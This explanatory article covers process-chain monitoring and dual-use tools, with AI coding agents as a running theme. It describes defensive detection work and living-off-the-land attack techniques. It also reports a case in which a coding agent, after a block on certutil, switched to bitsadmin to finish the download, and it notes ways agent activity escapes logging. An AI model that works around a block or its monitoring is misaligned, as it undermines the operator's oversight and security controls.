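# Monitoring process chains to detect dangerous combinations of legitimate tools used by automated systems

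## Processes, process trees and the software that records them

Process monitoring is a computer security technique in which software records which programs run on a computer, which program started each one, under whose account and with what arguments. The software raises an alert when the combination resembles an attack. Vendors sell it as endpoint detection and response (EDR), though "endpoint monitor" is a plainer name. The technique matters most when an intruder uses only tools that are already on the machine. A virus scanner finds nothing in that case, because every file is legitimate and only the combination of tools is unusual.

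AI agents now string the same tools together as part of permitted work. An agent here is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as reading a file, running a command or installing a package, and tools carry them out. Its operator is the person or organisation it runs for and whose instructions it should follow. Alerts from a machine with an agent are harder to interpret because an odd series of commands may come from an intruder, from an agent doing its job, or from an agent doing something its operator never wanted.

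### How one program starts another

A process is a running instance of a program, which is a file on disk. If a program is started twice, two processes run from the same file, each with its own ID number, memory and command line. A process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to start another process, open a file or contact another machine.

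On Linux, starting a program usually takes two of these requests. The first, fork, duplicates the process that makes it. According to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the duplicate (the child) gets its own process number and carries the number of the original (the parent) as its parent number. The two start with the same memory contents, but neither can change the other's afterwards. The second request, execve, replaces the program that the child is running and passes the new program a list of arguments. People often describe this step as starting a new process, which the Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* (2026) calls highly misleading because the process number stays the same.

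The number of processes can differ from the number of programs run. A process that forks and never calls execve adds a process without starting a new program, while a process that calls execve three times runs three programs under one process ID. According to the fork manual, the fork function in the GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, has long made the clone system call instead of the fork system call. A monitor that watches only for the fork system call would therefore miss most ordinary process creation.

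On Windows, a single call creates a process and passes it a command line, according to Microsoft's *CreateProcessA function (processthreadsapi.h)*. The new process runs with the caller's rights, unless the caller uses one of the separate functions for starting a process as another user. "Parent" is a looser term here than on Linux, because the new process runs independently of its creator. Microsoft's *Create processes* uses the parent-child language only "for simplicity", and CODE Magazine's *Process Management* adds that Windows does not maintain these relationships. A monitor on Windows therefore does best to record the parent when the process is created.

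At each start, a monitor typically stores the process number, the parent, the path of the program, the command line, the user account and the time. Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created* describes the Windows log entry that holds these fields, and Linux has a close equivalent. Most of the fields come with some catch:

- **Process number.** It identifies a process only while that process runs. Windows hands old numbers out again, so Sysmon, Microsoft's free activity recorder, attaches a second identifier to each process that stays unique, as Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* explains.
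- **Program path and command line.** These can disagree. The caller writes the command line, and on Linux only convention makes its first word the name of the program. On Windows, a caller that asks for `C:\Program Files\MyApp` without quotation marks will run `C:\Program.exe` if such a file exists.
- **User account.** Linux keeps several. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* lists, among others, the account whose rights the process currently uses and the account that originally logged in. The second stays fixed even when the user switches to another account, which makes it the better guide to who began the session.

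The command line is often the most informative field, but the Windows log entry leaves it empty unless an administrator turns on command-line logging. In Microsoft's sample entry, the Windows desktop starts `rundll32.exe`, a program that runs code from whatever library its arguments name. The command line is blank, so a reader can't tell which library it used.

### A dependency update, as a monitor records it

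Suppose a developer opens a coding agent in a terminal and tells it to update the parser library and run the tests. The model responds with a request to run one shell command (a shell is the program that interprets typed commands). The work finishes half a minute later, and a monitor on the machine holds the record below. The example is fictitious, including the process numbers and tool names, but its structure is typical.

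| Role | Number | Parent | Program | Command line | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 4100 | 3980 | `/usr/local/bin/agent` | `agent` | 10:14:02 |
| Shell | 4127 | 4100 | `/bin/sh` | `sh -c "pkg update parser; runtests; echo done"` | 10:15:31 |
| Package manager | 4128 | 4127 | `/usr/bin/pkg` | `pkg update parser` | 10:15:31 |
| Install script | 4135 | 4128 | `/bin/sh` | `/bin/sh ./install.sh` | 10:15:36 |
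| Test runner | 4141 | 4127 | `/usr/bin/runtests` | `runtests` | 10:15:44 |

All five processes ran under the developer's account. Process 3980, the agent's parent, is the shell in the developer's terminal.

A machine's process tree contains all its processes, arranged by which started which. The table shows a small part of one. A process chain is a single line of descent through the tree. One chain in the table runs from the agent (4100) through the shell (4127) and the package manager (4128) to the install script (4135). The test runner is on a different chain. The shell started both the test runner and the package manager, so the install script is not an ancestor of the test runner. If the install script changed a file that the test runner later read, the tree would not show that link. Finding it requires a different method that tracks influence through files.

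Two rows have the same program, `/bin/sh`. When Linux executes a text file whose first line names an interpreter, it starts the interpreter and passes it the file's path as an argument. Someone who looked only at program paths would see a second shell, not the install script. The last part of the command, `echo done`, has no row because the shell runs `echo` itself instead of starting a new process.

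### The agent loop and what its log leaves out

Most agents share one design. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a system for monitoring agents from outside, describes three parts: a language model, a set of tools with the software that runs them, and a control loop that passes material between the two. The loop sends the model the instruction and the history so far. The model returns either a final response or a tool call, which is a request for the agent's software to run a command, edit a file or contact a service. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model.

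An agent's own log follows this loop. For the dependency update, it would contain one tool call with the text of the command and one result with the command's output. The monitor recorded four program starts for the same call. The log omits the others because the agent's software started only the shell, which then started the package manager and the test runner. The package manager unpacked the new version of the library and ran an install script it found there. The author of the parser library, who had no part in the conversation between the developer and the agent, therefore decided what process 4135 would do. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that a single shell command is enough to escape logging inside an agent framework.

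Real sessions can be much busier than the example. Miguel Hernández and Alessandro Lo Prete of Sysdig, a company that sells monitoring software, describe one in *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (2026). A coding agent went round the loop five times in ten seconds. The developer received a single response, while the kernel handled 64 execve events. If all of them belonged to the five rounds, there were about thirteen program starts per round, though perhaps fewer processes, for the reason given above. One session reported by a vendor is weak evidence of the average, but the mechanism is general, since any build tool, test suite or installer may start programs of its own.

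The agent's log can also record a tool call that adds no new entry to the process tree, such as when the agent's software edits a file itself, without a shell. The edit would appear only as file activity by process 4100, and only if the monitor collects file activity.

### Where the events come from

A monitor works from a trace, the time-ordered record of the process, file and network events it has collected. One process cannot directly see what another is doing, so the monitor has to get these events from the operating system, and each operating system has its own channels for providing them.

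On Windows, the general channel for recording events is Event Tracing for Windows. Microsoft's *About Event Tracing* divides it into providers, which emit events; controllers, which switch providers on and off; and consumers, which read events live or from a file. An endpoint monitor can act as a consumer, but it receives events only from providers that are switched on. Windows can also drop events when the consumer reads too slowly, the disk is too slow, or a single event exceeds 64 kilobytes, so a trace that shows nothing suspicious may be incomplete.

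Sysmon, now an optional part of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, logs each process start with the full command line of both the new process and its parent. It can also store a cryptographic hash of the program file, which helps identify a tool that has been renamed. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* lists file events for creation, overwriting, deletion and changed timestamps, but not for ordinary reads. If an install script read the developer's stored passwords, Sysmon would log the script's start but not the read.

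The Linux audit system records only events covered by rules that an administrator writes in advance. These can include attempts to read a file, even failed ones. In Red Hat's example, a rule watches the configuration file of the remote-login service, and a user tries to print that file with the `cat` command. The log entry gives the process ID of `cat` (3538), its parent's ID (2686), the account, the program path, the time and the fact that the attempt failed. The system stores the full command line in hexadecimal so that a user cannot choose arguments that would confuse the software reading the log. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* warns that collecting a lot of information can slow the machine down.

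The newest of these channels is eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel. Its inventors meant it for filtering network packets, but it is now a general way to run code at chosen points in the kernel. Because ordinary code running in the kernel could crash the whole machine, the kernel first checks each eBPF program and accepts it only if it is certain to finish and to stay within the memory it may use.

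AgentSight's eBPF programs run whenever a process executes a program, opens a file or makes a network connection. They follow process creation from the agent downwards, build the tree as it grows, and discard events from every other process before those events leave the kernel. In the dependency example, AgentSight would record all the file and network activity of processes 4100 to 4141 but none from the developer's web browser. Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown with one agent on three tasks, running each task three times. It averaged 2.9%, with 0.4% for compiling a code repository and 4.9% for writing code, so the abstract's claim of under 3% is true only of the average. The slowdown looks tolerable, though there were too few runs to measure such small differences reliably.

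| Channel | Process starts | File access | Network connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event Tracing for Windows | With the right provider on | With the right provider on | With the right provider on |
| Sysmon | Yes, with command lines | Creation, overwriting and deletion | Off by default |
| Linux audit system | Where a rule asks | Where a rule asks, reads included | Through rules or firewall tools |
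| eBPF, as in AgentSight | Yes | Opening of files | Outgoing connections |

### Observing, alerting and blocking

The software described so far only observes, recording what happened without evaluating it. Sysmon is designed to do only this. Microsoft describes its events as "observational, not interpretive" and adds that no single event indicates malicious activity by itself. Alerting is a further step, in which software compares the trace with a rule or a statistical model and notifies somebody of any match. Blocking means refusing an action or ending a process. The Linux audit system can reveal that someone broke a security policy, but Red Hat leaves prevention to other software such as SELinux, which restricts what each process may do. Commercial endpoint monitors commonly observe, alert and block.

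In practice, alerting and blocking differ in timing. In the example, eight seconds pass between the start of the install script and the start of the test runner. No analyst will open an alert, understand it and intervene in that time, so an alert about process 4135 leads to an investigation after the fact. Some alerts arrive early enough. Hernández and Lo Prete describe a rule that looks for command-line options that switch off an agent's safety controls, and it fires when the agent starts, before the agent has run anything. Blocking can be fast enough in every case, but its mistakes do more harm. A needless alert wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a needless block stops the install script halfway, leaves the library in an unknown state and makes the tests fail for a reason that neither the developer nor the agent can easily find.

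Each judgement a monitor makes has one of four outcomes, whether the monitor alerts or blocks. Four install scripts that might have run as process 4135 illustrate these outcomes for a rule that raises an alert whenever a descendant of a package manager connects to an address other than the official package registry.

| What the install script does | Harmful? | Alert? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
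| Sends the developer's login keys to a stranger's server | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| Adds a command to a file that the test runner will later execute | Yes | No | Miss |
| Downloads a component from the library maker's own server | No | Yes | False alarm |
| Compiles a component on the machine | No | No | Correct silence |

The rule misses the planted command because the command runs under the test runner, process 4141, which does not descend from the package manager. The rule would miss it even if the command contacted the same stranger's server.

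The people who operate a monitor cannot identify these outcomes from the screen alone. A hit and a false alarm produce the same alert, so somebody has to investigate to tell them apart. When there is no alert, usually nobody investigates whether that is a miss or a correct silence, so misses tend to be discovered only through the damage. Some misses are unrelated to the quality of the rule. For example, on a Windows machine where Sysmon is the only source and its network events are still off, the script that sends away the login keys goes undetected, which moves it from the first row of the table to the second.

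## Legitimate tools and what makes a combination dangerous

The dependency update used only programs that a developer would expect to find on the machine. That would still be true if the install script had stolen the developer's login keys, which takes only a shell and a download tool. A dual-use tool is a legitimate program that serves both ordinary administration and attack, and attackers who rely on such tools are said to be living off the land (LOTL). The main public guide to the practice is *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (February 2024), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partner agencies in five countries. The guide draws partly on simulated attacks, in which CISA's testers frequently lived off the land and the defenders rarely noticed.

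### Tools with two uses

Windows includes a command-line program called certutil for handling certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity to each other. It can also download files from the web and decode a program disguised as text. LOLBAS's *Certutil.exe*, an entry in a public catalogue of misused Windows programs, lists both functions as available to users without administrator rights. MITRE's *certutil* (2017, still updated) lists 14 groups of attackers that have used the tool. It also records that intruders used certutil to decode an archive in the 2025 wiper attacks on Poland, which used software that destroys data.

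The Windows command-line tool schtasks creates, changes and runs scheduled tasks on a local or remote computer. Administrators use it for jobs such as nightly clean-ups. *ProblemChild* (Filar and French, 2020) describes its use in Petya, ransomware that hit mainly Ukrainian companies in June 2017. Petya was malware, but it used Windows' own tools to steal passwords, run itself, schedule a task and wipe logs. A single attack can therefore use both malware and legitimate tools.

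PsExec is a Microsoft remote administration program that runs commands on other machines over the network. It often runs them with the rights of SYSTEM, the most powerful built-in Windows account. Intruders can use it to move from one machine to the next, just as an administrator can use it to repair a computer in another building. CISA's testers keep finding organisations that have exempted PsExec from their controls too broadly because their administrators use it regularly.

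Intruders also use commercial remote management products. CrowdStrike (2025), a company that sells endpoint monitors, describes an intruder who installed more than 30 of them in one organisation at once. Intruders install several so that if defenders find one, another remains. This isn't strictly living off the land, since the intruder brings the tools, but virus scanners have the same difficulty with them because they are genuine products that IT departments pay for.

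### Why lists of malicious files miss them

A traditional virus scanner compares each file with a list of known malicious ones, often using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. An intruder who uses certutil runs the same file as an administrator, with the same hash and the same valid Microsoft signature. The scanner therefore can't use the hash to catch intruders without also raising an alert whenever anyone uses the tool to manage a certificate. CISA warns that these trusted hashes and signatures can mislead defenders into thinking that the programs are safe no matter who runs them.

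A list of suspicious command lines works somewhat better, because misuse often shows in the arguments, but attackers can still evade it easily. Some Windows tools accept shortened forms of their own commands, which a rule that matches only the full text will miss. CISA also reports that attackers change file names and paths to avoid rules that match known ones.

Administrators need these tools, and CISA advises against blocking them indiscriminately, even though a complete block would stop the misuse. It suggests that organisations choose a small set of administrative tools, log their use in detail, and block or raise alerts on the rest.

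The problem appears to be common. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020 according to an infographic from CrowdStrike (2026). These figures count only the vendor's own detections, so they exclude attacks that its products missed and attacks on organisations that aren't customers. The rise could partly reflect changes in what the company monitors. The figures also cover more than dual-use tools. CrowdStrike's explanation mentions intruders who logged in with valid passwords or came through approved cloud services, and some of those intrusions may never have produced an unusual process. The figures suggest that scanning for malicious files leaves a large gap, but they don't show that 82% of attacks consist of tool combinations that a process monitor could catch.

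### Order, ancestry and data flow

If neither the program nor the single command shows whether an action is harmful, a monitor has to look at how actions relate to each other. A dangerous combination is a set of actions that are each acceptable alone but harmful together because of their order, ancestry or data flow. In research on AI agents, *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a harmful chain as a series of tool calls that each look harmless in isolation but together enable harm, which becomes apparent only at the last step.

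For two actions A and B, the three relations are as follows.

| Relation | It holds when | What a monitor needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Order | B happens after A, on the same machine and within a set time | The time of each event |
| Ancestry | The process that does B descends from the process that does A | Process and parent numbers |
| Data flow | Something that A read reaches B, which sends it, stores it or runs it | File and network events, and sometimes the data itself |

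The time limit matters for order, because without one almost any two events on a machine would qualify. Data flow always implies order, since B can't use what A hasn't yet read, but order implies neither data flow nor ancestry. Data flow doesn't require ancestry, as in the example of the command planted for the test runner.

Ancestry guarantees a little data flow, because a parent process sets its child's command line. Ancestry therefore shows that a channel existed between the two processes, but not whether a particular secret went through it.

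Legitimate tools can be dangerous when used in a particular order. CISA gives an example from a domain controller, the server that holds the accounts and hashed passwords for a whole Windows network. State-sponsored intruders used vssadmin to take a snapshot of the system drive, then used ntdsutil on the account database and copied the database out of the snapshot. Both tools are built in, and administrators have legitimate uses for them. A monitor can catch the pair from times and command lines alone, by looking for the second command soon after the first on a domain controller. It doesn't need to know which process started which, so the rule works even if the intruder types the commands in two separate windows. A monitor that waits until the intruder copies the database may raise the alert too late.

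**Ancestry.** A common warning sign is Microsoft Word starting PowerShell, the Windows scripting shell. Many people have both programs open, so the order in which they start means little, but Word starting PowerShell is unusual because writing a document rarely requires a script. A common explanation is that somebody opened an email attachment with a hidden script inside. Filar and French give a rule that matches when the parent is Word, Excel or PowerPoint and the child is one of four programs that run scripts or commands. CISA gives a Linux counterpart, in which a text editor starts a network tool such as `curl`. It also warns that attackers can disguise the link between parent and child or leave the child without a parent, in which case the rule doesn't match.

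Data flow can link processes when order and ancestry are not enough. Suppose an intruder uses certutil to download a text file and decode it into a program, then has the task scheduler run that program an hour later. The order of these events is weak evidence, because people download things and start programs all day. Ancestry doesn't connect them either, because the scheduler starts the program and certutil isn't among its ancestors. But a monitor that records both certutil writing the program file and the later process running it can link the two events through that file.

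### A secrets file and an outside server

Reading a file of passwords and contacting an outside server are both routine. Suppose the developer's project has a file with the test database's password, and the test runner has to read that file. The table lists four things that might happen around that read.

| What happens | Read comes first? | Ancestry? | Secret reaches the server? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
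| The package manager downloads the library and disconnects, then the test runner reads the file | No | No | No | No |
| The test runner reads the file, then the developer's browser loads a news page | Yes | No | No | No |
| The test runner reads the file, then logs in to the test database on an outside server | Yes | Same process | Yes | No |
| The test runner reads the file and copies the password into its log, which another program uploads to a public website | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

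The order of events is enough to clear the download in the first row. The package manager disconnected before the test runner read the password, so the password can't have left through that connection. If the connection had stayed open, the order in which the two events began would not rule that out.

A monitor can treat the pair as dangerous based on order alone only when no permitted activity produces that order. Suppose a machine only signs finished software, and its policy forbids any process that has read the signing key from making an outside connection afterwards. A connection after the read breaks the policy whether or not the process sent the key, so the monitor needs only the process number and the times of the two events. On the developer's laptop, the same policy would block the database login in the third row and make the tests fail. If the policy covered the whole machine rather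 than only the process that did the reading, it would also block the browser.

On the laptop, only data flow distinguishes the news page from the leaked log. Ancestry doesn't help because it is absent in both cases. Records of file openings and connections are also of limited use, because they show that a process could have passed on a secret but usually not that it did. Following the secret from the test runner into the log and on to the uploading program requires a method that tracks influence through files.

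Even perfect tracking wouldn't distinguish the database login from the leaked log, because the password leaves the machine in both. The difference is that the test runner sends the password to the database it was created for, while the log exposes it to the public, who were never meant to read it.

### Backups, installers and deployment scripts

Some ordinary jobs meet all of the definition's structural tests. A nightly backup reads every file it can, including secrets, packs them into an archive and sends it to a server outside the organisation. A data thief does the same, so all three relations can hold in both cases and the two process trees may look alike.

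CISA recommends that organisations set out in advance how each automated system should behave, including the hours it runs, the machines it connects and the accounts it can affect. Because the backup is predictable, it stands out if it runs outside its set hours or sends its archive to a new address. A monitor that records network addresses can therefore detect an intruder who changes the destination in the backup's settings, but not one who steals the password to the storage account and collects the archive from there, because the backup itself runs as before.

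Dangerous combinations are harder to define in advance for installers, because installers are meant to download code and run it. A rule against that combination would raise an alert on most software installations, including the library update. Monitors therefore look for other signs that a download is unusual. For example, MITRE's *CertUtil Download With URLCache and Split Arguments* (2021) describes it as uncommon for certutil to save files in folders where any user can write, and advises analysts to examine the file and the reputation of the address it came from.

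In a case from June 2026, those clues conflicted. According to The Hacker News, the security company Sophos found that OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, had tried to download a Python installer with certutil. When Sophos's software blocked the attempt, the agent switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that attackers use for downloads. The choice of tool was suspicious, and so was the order, since Sophos regards a change of method after a block as the mark of a live attacker. The installer, however, came from Python's real website. One example from a week of one vendor's data can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a combination on a defender's list can have a harmless purpose.

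Software downloaded from a trustworthy address can also be dangerous. CrowdStrike lists attacks through software suppliers among the defining tactics of 2025. In these attacks, the intruder alters a genuine product or package before anyone installs it. The developer's package manager could contact the official registry, download the right library and still run an install script that steals keys.

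The third difficult case is an administrator's deployment script, which might log in to 200 machines within ten minutes, copy a program to each and run it with administrator rights. An intruder spreading ransomware through a company would leave much the same record. When Filar and French tested a system that scores how suspicious parent-child pairs are, the main source of false alarms was an administrator's machine that used PowerShell scripts for jobs such as sending out updates.

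Exempting one script, run by one account from that machine, is safer than exempting the whole machine, because an intruder who took the machine over would then have the exemption too. CISA advises administrators to do privileged work only from dedicated workstations. If an organisation follows that advice, the same script started from an ordinary laptop is a good reason for an alert.

### When the same combination is permitted

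Suppose an administrator runs a deployment script on Tuesday, and on Wednesday an intruder who has taken over the administrator's workstation runs it again with the same arguments. The process tree, account and command lines are the same on both days. If the intruder has replaced the program that the script distributes, the file's hash could reveal the change. But the hash will match if the script already installs an old, vulnerable version and the intruder only wants that version back on every machine. CrowdStrike acknowledges that behaviour alone can be a poor guide to whether someone was authorised to use a tool, particularly when the intruder has stolen a password.

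Whether a combination of tools is dangerous depends partly on whether its use was permitted, which can't be determined from the processes alone. The account, machine, time and destination are useful signs of permission, but none is fully reliable. Checking other records, such as a calendar of planned maintenance, can make a monitor more accurate. When an agent runs the commands, the closest equivalent to that calendar is the operator's instructions, which a process record doesn't contain.

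Whether an action is permitted also doesn't determine whether it is harmful. An administrator with full approval may send a faulty update to all 200 machines, and an employee may use a forbidden remote control program only to help a colleague with a spreadsheet. A monitor that checks only permission will miss the faulty update and flag the remote control program. An organisation might want that alert, since using a forbidden tool breaches policy, but it shouldn't count the alert as a detected attack.

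The people who receive the alerts often don't know what was permitted. CISA finds that security staff frequently work apart from the IT teams whose jobs they monitor, so they can't establish what normal activity looks like. CISA adds that an investigation in a large organisation may take several months, during which the intruder can extend their access.

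## Rules, rarity scores and the problem of rare attacks

Each alert may require an investigation, so a monitor has to pick a few events out of millions. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), divides the methods into two kinds. Signature detection relies on written descriptions of behaviour judged undesirable in advance, so it copes badly with new attacks. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a user or machine as suspect, so it raises alerts on harmless novelties.

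### Written rules

The simplest useful rule looks at one process start and its parent. In plain pseudocode, the rule about a document editor that starts a shell is:

```
for each process start:
    if the parent is a document editor
    and the new program is a shell:
        raise an alert
```

When the record of a new process arrives, the monitor uses the parent process ID in it to look up the parent's program, then checks whether that program is on a list of document editors. If it is, the monitor checks whether the new program is on a list of shells. The only state it keeps is a table of running processes.

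This rule does not match the dependency update, because none of the five processes is a document editor. Changing "document editor" to "package manager" would make it match process 4135, the install script, since `/usr/bin/pkg` started `/bin/sh`. The changed rule would also raise an alert on many ordinary installations, as would a rule against downloading and running code.

A sequence rule connects two or more events. The rule about a package manager's descendants missed the command planted for the test runner, but a sequence rule can catch it because the install script and the test runner both descend from the shell that the agent started.

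```
event A: a package manager starts a shell
event B: any process connects to an outside address
         other than the package registry

raise an alert if
    B follows A within 60 seconds, and
    both processes descend from the same shell S, and
    the agent started S
```

Suppose the planted command contacts the stranger's server three seconds after the tests begin. The monitor then goes through these steps:

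| Time | Event | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15:31 | Agent 4100 starts shell 4127 | Notes 4127 as a possible S |
| 10:15:31 | Shell 4127 starts package manager 4128 | Nothing |
| 10:15:36 | Package manager 4128 starts shell 4135 | Matches A, climbs the tree to 4127 and stores the match until 10:16:36 |
| 10:15:44 | Shell 4127 starts test runner 4141 | Nothing |
| 10:15:47 | The planted command, under 4141, contacts the server | Matches B, climbs to 4127, finds the stored match and raises an alert |

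The condition on S matters because almost all processes on a Linux machine share some ancestor, if only the first process that the kernel started. Requiring S to be a shell that the agent started ties the two events to one tool call. But this means an attack can avoid the rule by accident. If the agent had updated the library in one tool call and run the tests in another, the two events would have come from different shells and there would have been no alert. The time window has a similar weakness, because a planted command can trigger no alert by waiting two minutes.

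The rule also fires when the test runner logs in as usual to the test database on an outside server, because the events, their order and their ancestor are the same. Whoever wrote the rule can exempt the database's address, but will probably have to add a similar exemption for the next project.

Such repairs can make a rule miss real attacks. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, gives an example with reverse shells, in which the victim's machine connects out to an attacker and gives them a command prompt. One common form of the attack resembles a harmless command that checks whether a network port is open, except that the attack contains the characters `>&`, which redirect output. If an engineer changes the rule to require those characters, it stops flagging the harmless command but also misses another working reverse shell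 that redirects its output differently. Even a rule that balances false alarms against missed attacks goes out of date as the network changes.

### Rarity scores

A rarity score replaces the list of suspicious pairs with a count of what normally happens. The monitor counts how many programs each parent has started and how many of those were a particular child. The second count divided by the first gives P(child | parent), the probability of that child given that parent. The score is then:

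```
score = −log2 P(child | parent)
```

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the pair is half as common. Two made-up examples show how much depends on the parent:

| Parent | Programs started | Shells among them | P(shell given parent) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document editor | 10,000 | 2 | 0.0002 | 12.3 bits |
| Coding agent | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |

A score of 12.3 bits is slightly more surprising than twelve heads in a row from a fair coin. A score of 0.15 bits is much less surprising than a single head, so the pair provides almost no information. If an intruder ran commands through the coding agent, the intrusion would be hard to detect from this score.

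Logarithmic scores can be added along a chain because the probabilities multiply, provided each step depends only on the one before. Suppose that 1 in 100 programs started by a shell is the package manager and that 1 in 5 programs started by the package manager is a shell. The chain from the agent to the install script then scores 0.15 + 6.6 + 2.3, or about 9.1 bits. Because the total grows with the length of the chain, a long, routine software build can score higher than a two-step attack. A monitor that adds scores should therefore compare chains of similar length.

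Pairs that have never occurred have a probability of zero, which makes their score infinite. A common fix is to add one to the count of every possible child. With 100 possible children, a child that has never appeared in 10,000 starts then gets a probability of 1/10,100, or a score of 13.3 bits. If the parent has started only three programs so far, the same child gets 1/103, or 6.7 bits. The lower score is reasonable, since three starts are little basis for calling anything unusual.

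Rare activity is not necessarily harmful, as when a developer uses a new tool for the first time, and an intruder can avoid looking unusual by copying an administrator's daily routine. Axelsson also warns that an attacker can teach an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary, presumably by repeating it often enough.

### Two early systems that learned from examples

Rarity works better alongside some evidence of what attacks look like. ProblemChild (2020), by Filar and French, was an early attempt to combine the two. Its classifier first scored each parent-child pair from 0 to 1 by how much it resembled attacks in the training data. The classifier used the two programs' names and digital signatures, the rights and accounts they ran under, the command-line text and how long the process lasted.

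ProblemChild also used prevalence, a percentile based on P(child | parent) in the local network. It multiplied the classifier's score by one minus the prevalence. A pair with a classifier score of 0.9 and a prevalence of 0.95 received a final score of 0.045. With a prevalence of 0.1, it would have received 0.81. An algorithm then divided the network's processes into closely connected groups, and ProblemChild listed every group whose highest-scoring member reached a threshold.

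Filar and French trained the classifier on three days of ordinary activity from their own company and on attack techniques and malware that they ran deliberately. They set the threshold at 0.38 to keep the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that the system flags, below 3%. At that threshold, a group could be listed only if it contained at least one pair with a prevalence of 0.62 or lower, however malicious the classifier rated its pairs. This suppressed a lot of noise but would also have hidden any attack made up entirely of more common pairs.

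ProblemChild's main test used a recorded imitation of APT3, a hacking group with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. ProblemChild reduced about 50,000 process starts to 40 groups of roughly four to six events each. That saves reading time, but the number of real attacks among the 40 groups matters just as much. It recognised runs of reconnaissance commands and several attempts to move between machines, but missed remote desktop sessions and the creation of a new account. It tended to miss attacks that involved a single process start followed by file or network activity. The test was also easier than real life because hardly anybody else was using the machines, so the attack stood out.

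A year later, *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) addressed the shortage of labelled attacks. Its system, LOLAL, used records from Microsoft's commercial endpoint monitor and covered five Windows tools, including certutil and bitsadmin. It classified each command line together with that of its parent process, and left out longer sequences because they would have needed more storage and processing.

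LOLAL represented the words of a command line as numbers based on the contexts in which they usually appeared. It also scored each word by how strongly it was associated with malicious use of a particular tool. It used active learning, in which the system chooses which examples a human expert should label next. LOLAL chose the commands that were hardest for it to classify and those most unlike the rest of their class. In a simulated run, it started with 10 labels, added five per round and levelled off in fewer than 30 rounds, so about 160 labels were enough.

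On 1,987 labelled commands, LOLAL's classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96 (a combined measure of how many attacks it caught and how many of its alerts were right), with an average false alarm rate of 2%. But 1,533 of those commands, or 77%, were malicious, and all of them had already matched a hand-written rule. Two of the highest-scoring words, "aptsimulator" and "attackiq", were traces of simulated attacks, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise simulations. The labelled commands came from a set of 10,522. When an expert checked commands that LOLAL had selected from the unlabelled remainder, the classifier was right about 58% of them in the first round, 63% in the second and 73% in the third. These commands were chosen to be hard, so the lower figures don't contradict the 0.96, but they better indicate how the system would perform on difficult commands.

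### Why most alerts are false

Precision, the share of alerts that point to real harm, matters more to an analyst than the false alarm rate. It depends heavily on how rare attacks are, so even a monitor with a false alarm rate of 2% can have low precision. Suppose a company's machines start 10 million processes a day, of which 10 are hostile, and its monitor catches 90% of the hostile ones with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor would raise 9 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day, a precision of about 0.09%.

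| | Process starts a day | Share flagged | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | 0.1% | about 10,000 |

About one alert in 1,100 is real. Checking the false ones at five minutes each would take more than a hundred analysts a full working day. Catching all 10 hostile starts would hardly help, since the analysts would still have to find 10 real alerts among 10,010. Reducing the false alarm rate to one in a million would leave 9 real alerts and 10 false ones.

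Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection, using the example of a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions that each touched ten records. Even if the detector caught everything, only 66% of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. People judging such a test tend to ignore how rare the thing they're looking for is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but drew on research in power stations and paper mills to argue that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

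The calculation with 10 million starts leaves out an advantage for the defender. An intrusion usually involves several hostile processes, and catching one may be enough. If all 10 hostile starts belong to one intrusion, a strict monitor with a 20% chance of catching each has an 89% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that the misses are independent, but an intruder who has found one way around the monitor will probably use it again.

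*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes separate models for 16 Windows tools. The 13 models with enough data for a test averaged 99.4% accuracy. In a virtual machine, the models flagged all 83 malicious commands, some of which came from the training data, while Microsoft's built-in scanner caught 8. But on a live stream of commands from many customers' machines, the models raised far more false alarms than expected. Stamp attributed this to the low base rate of malicious commands and advised against sending such a model's results to analysts without further filtering.

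A detector can also have high accuracy and still miss many attacks. Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,049 Windows commands for *SENTINEL*, of which 6,613 were harmless. A detector that labelled them all harmless would be 94% accurate. They trained BERT, a language model, as a detector, and it reached 99.3% accuracy on a sample with a similar mix. It then caught only 58% of 50 commands from reports on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against US infrastructure.

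Their own system, SENTINEL, adds a component that reads the command character by character, which helps when an attacker has disguised the text, and another that considers up to five commands from the same hour. It caught 94% of the Volt Typhoon commands and wrongly flagged 10% of 50 harmless ones. The harmless commands used the same tools as the attacks, so 10% probably overstates the false alarm rate on everyday activity. But 50 harmless commands are far too few to show whether a detector could achieve one false alarm in a million. SENTINEL also has a separate anomaly score for unfamiliar commands, with a threshold that Shoeb and colleagues set so that 5% of harmless commands exceed it. At that rate, the 10 million process starts above would produce half a million commands a day to review.

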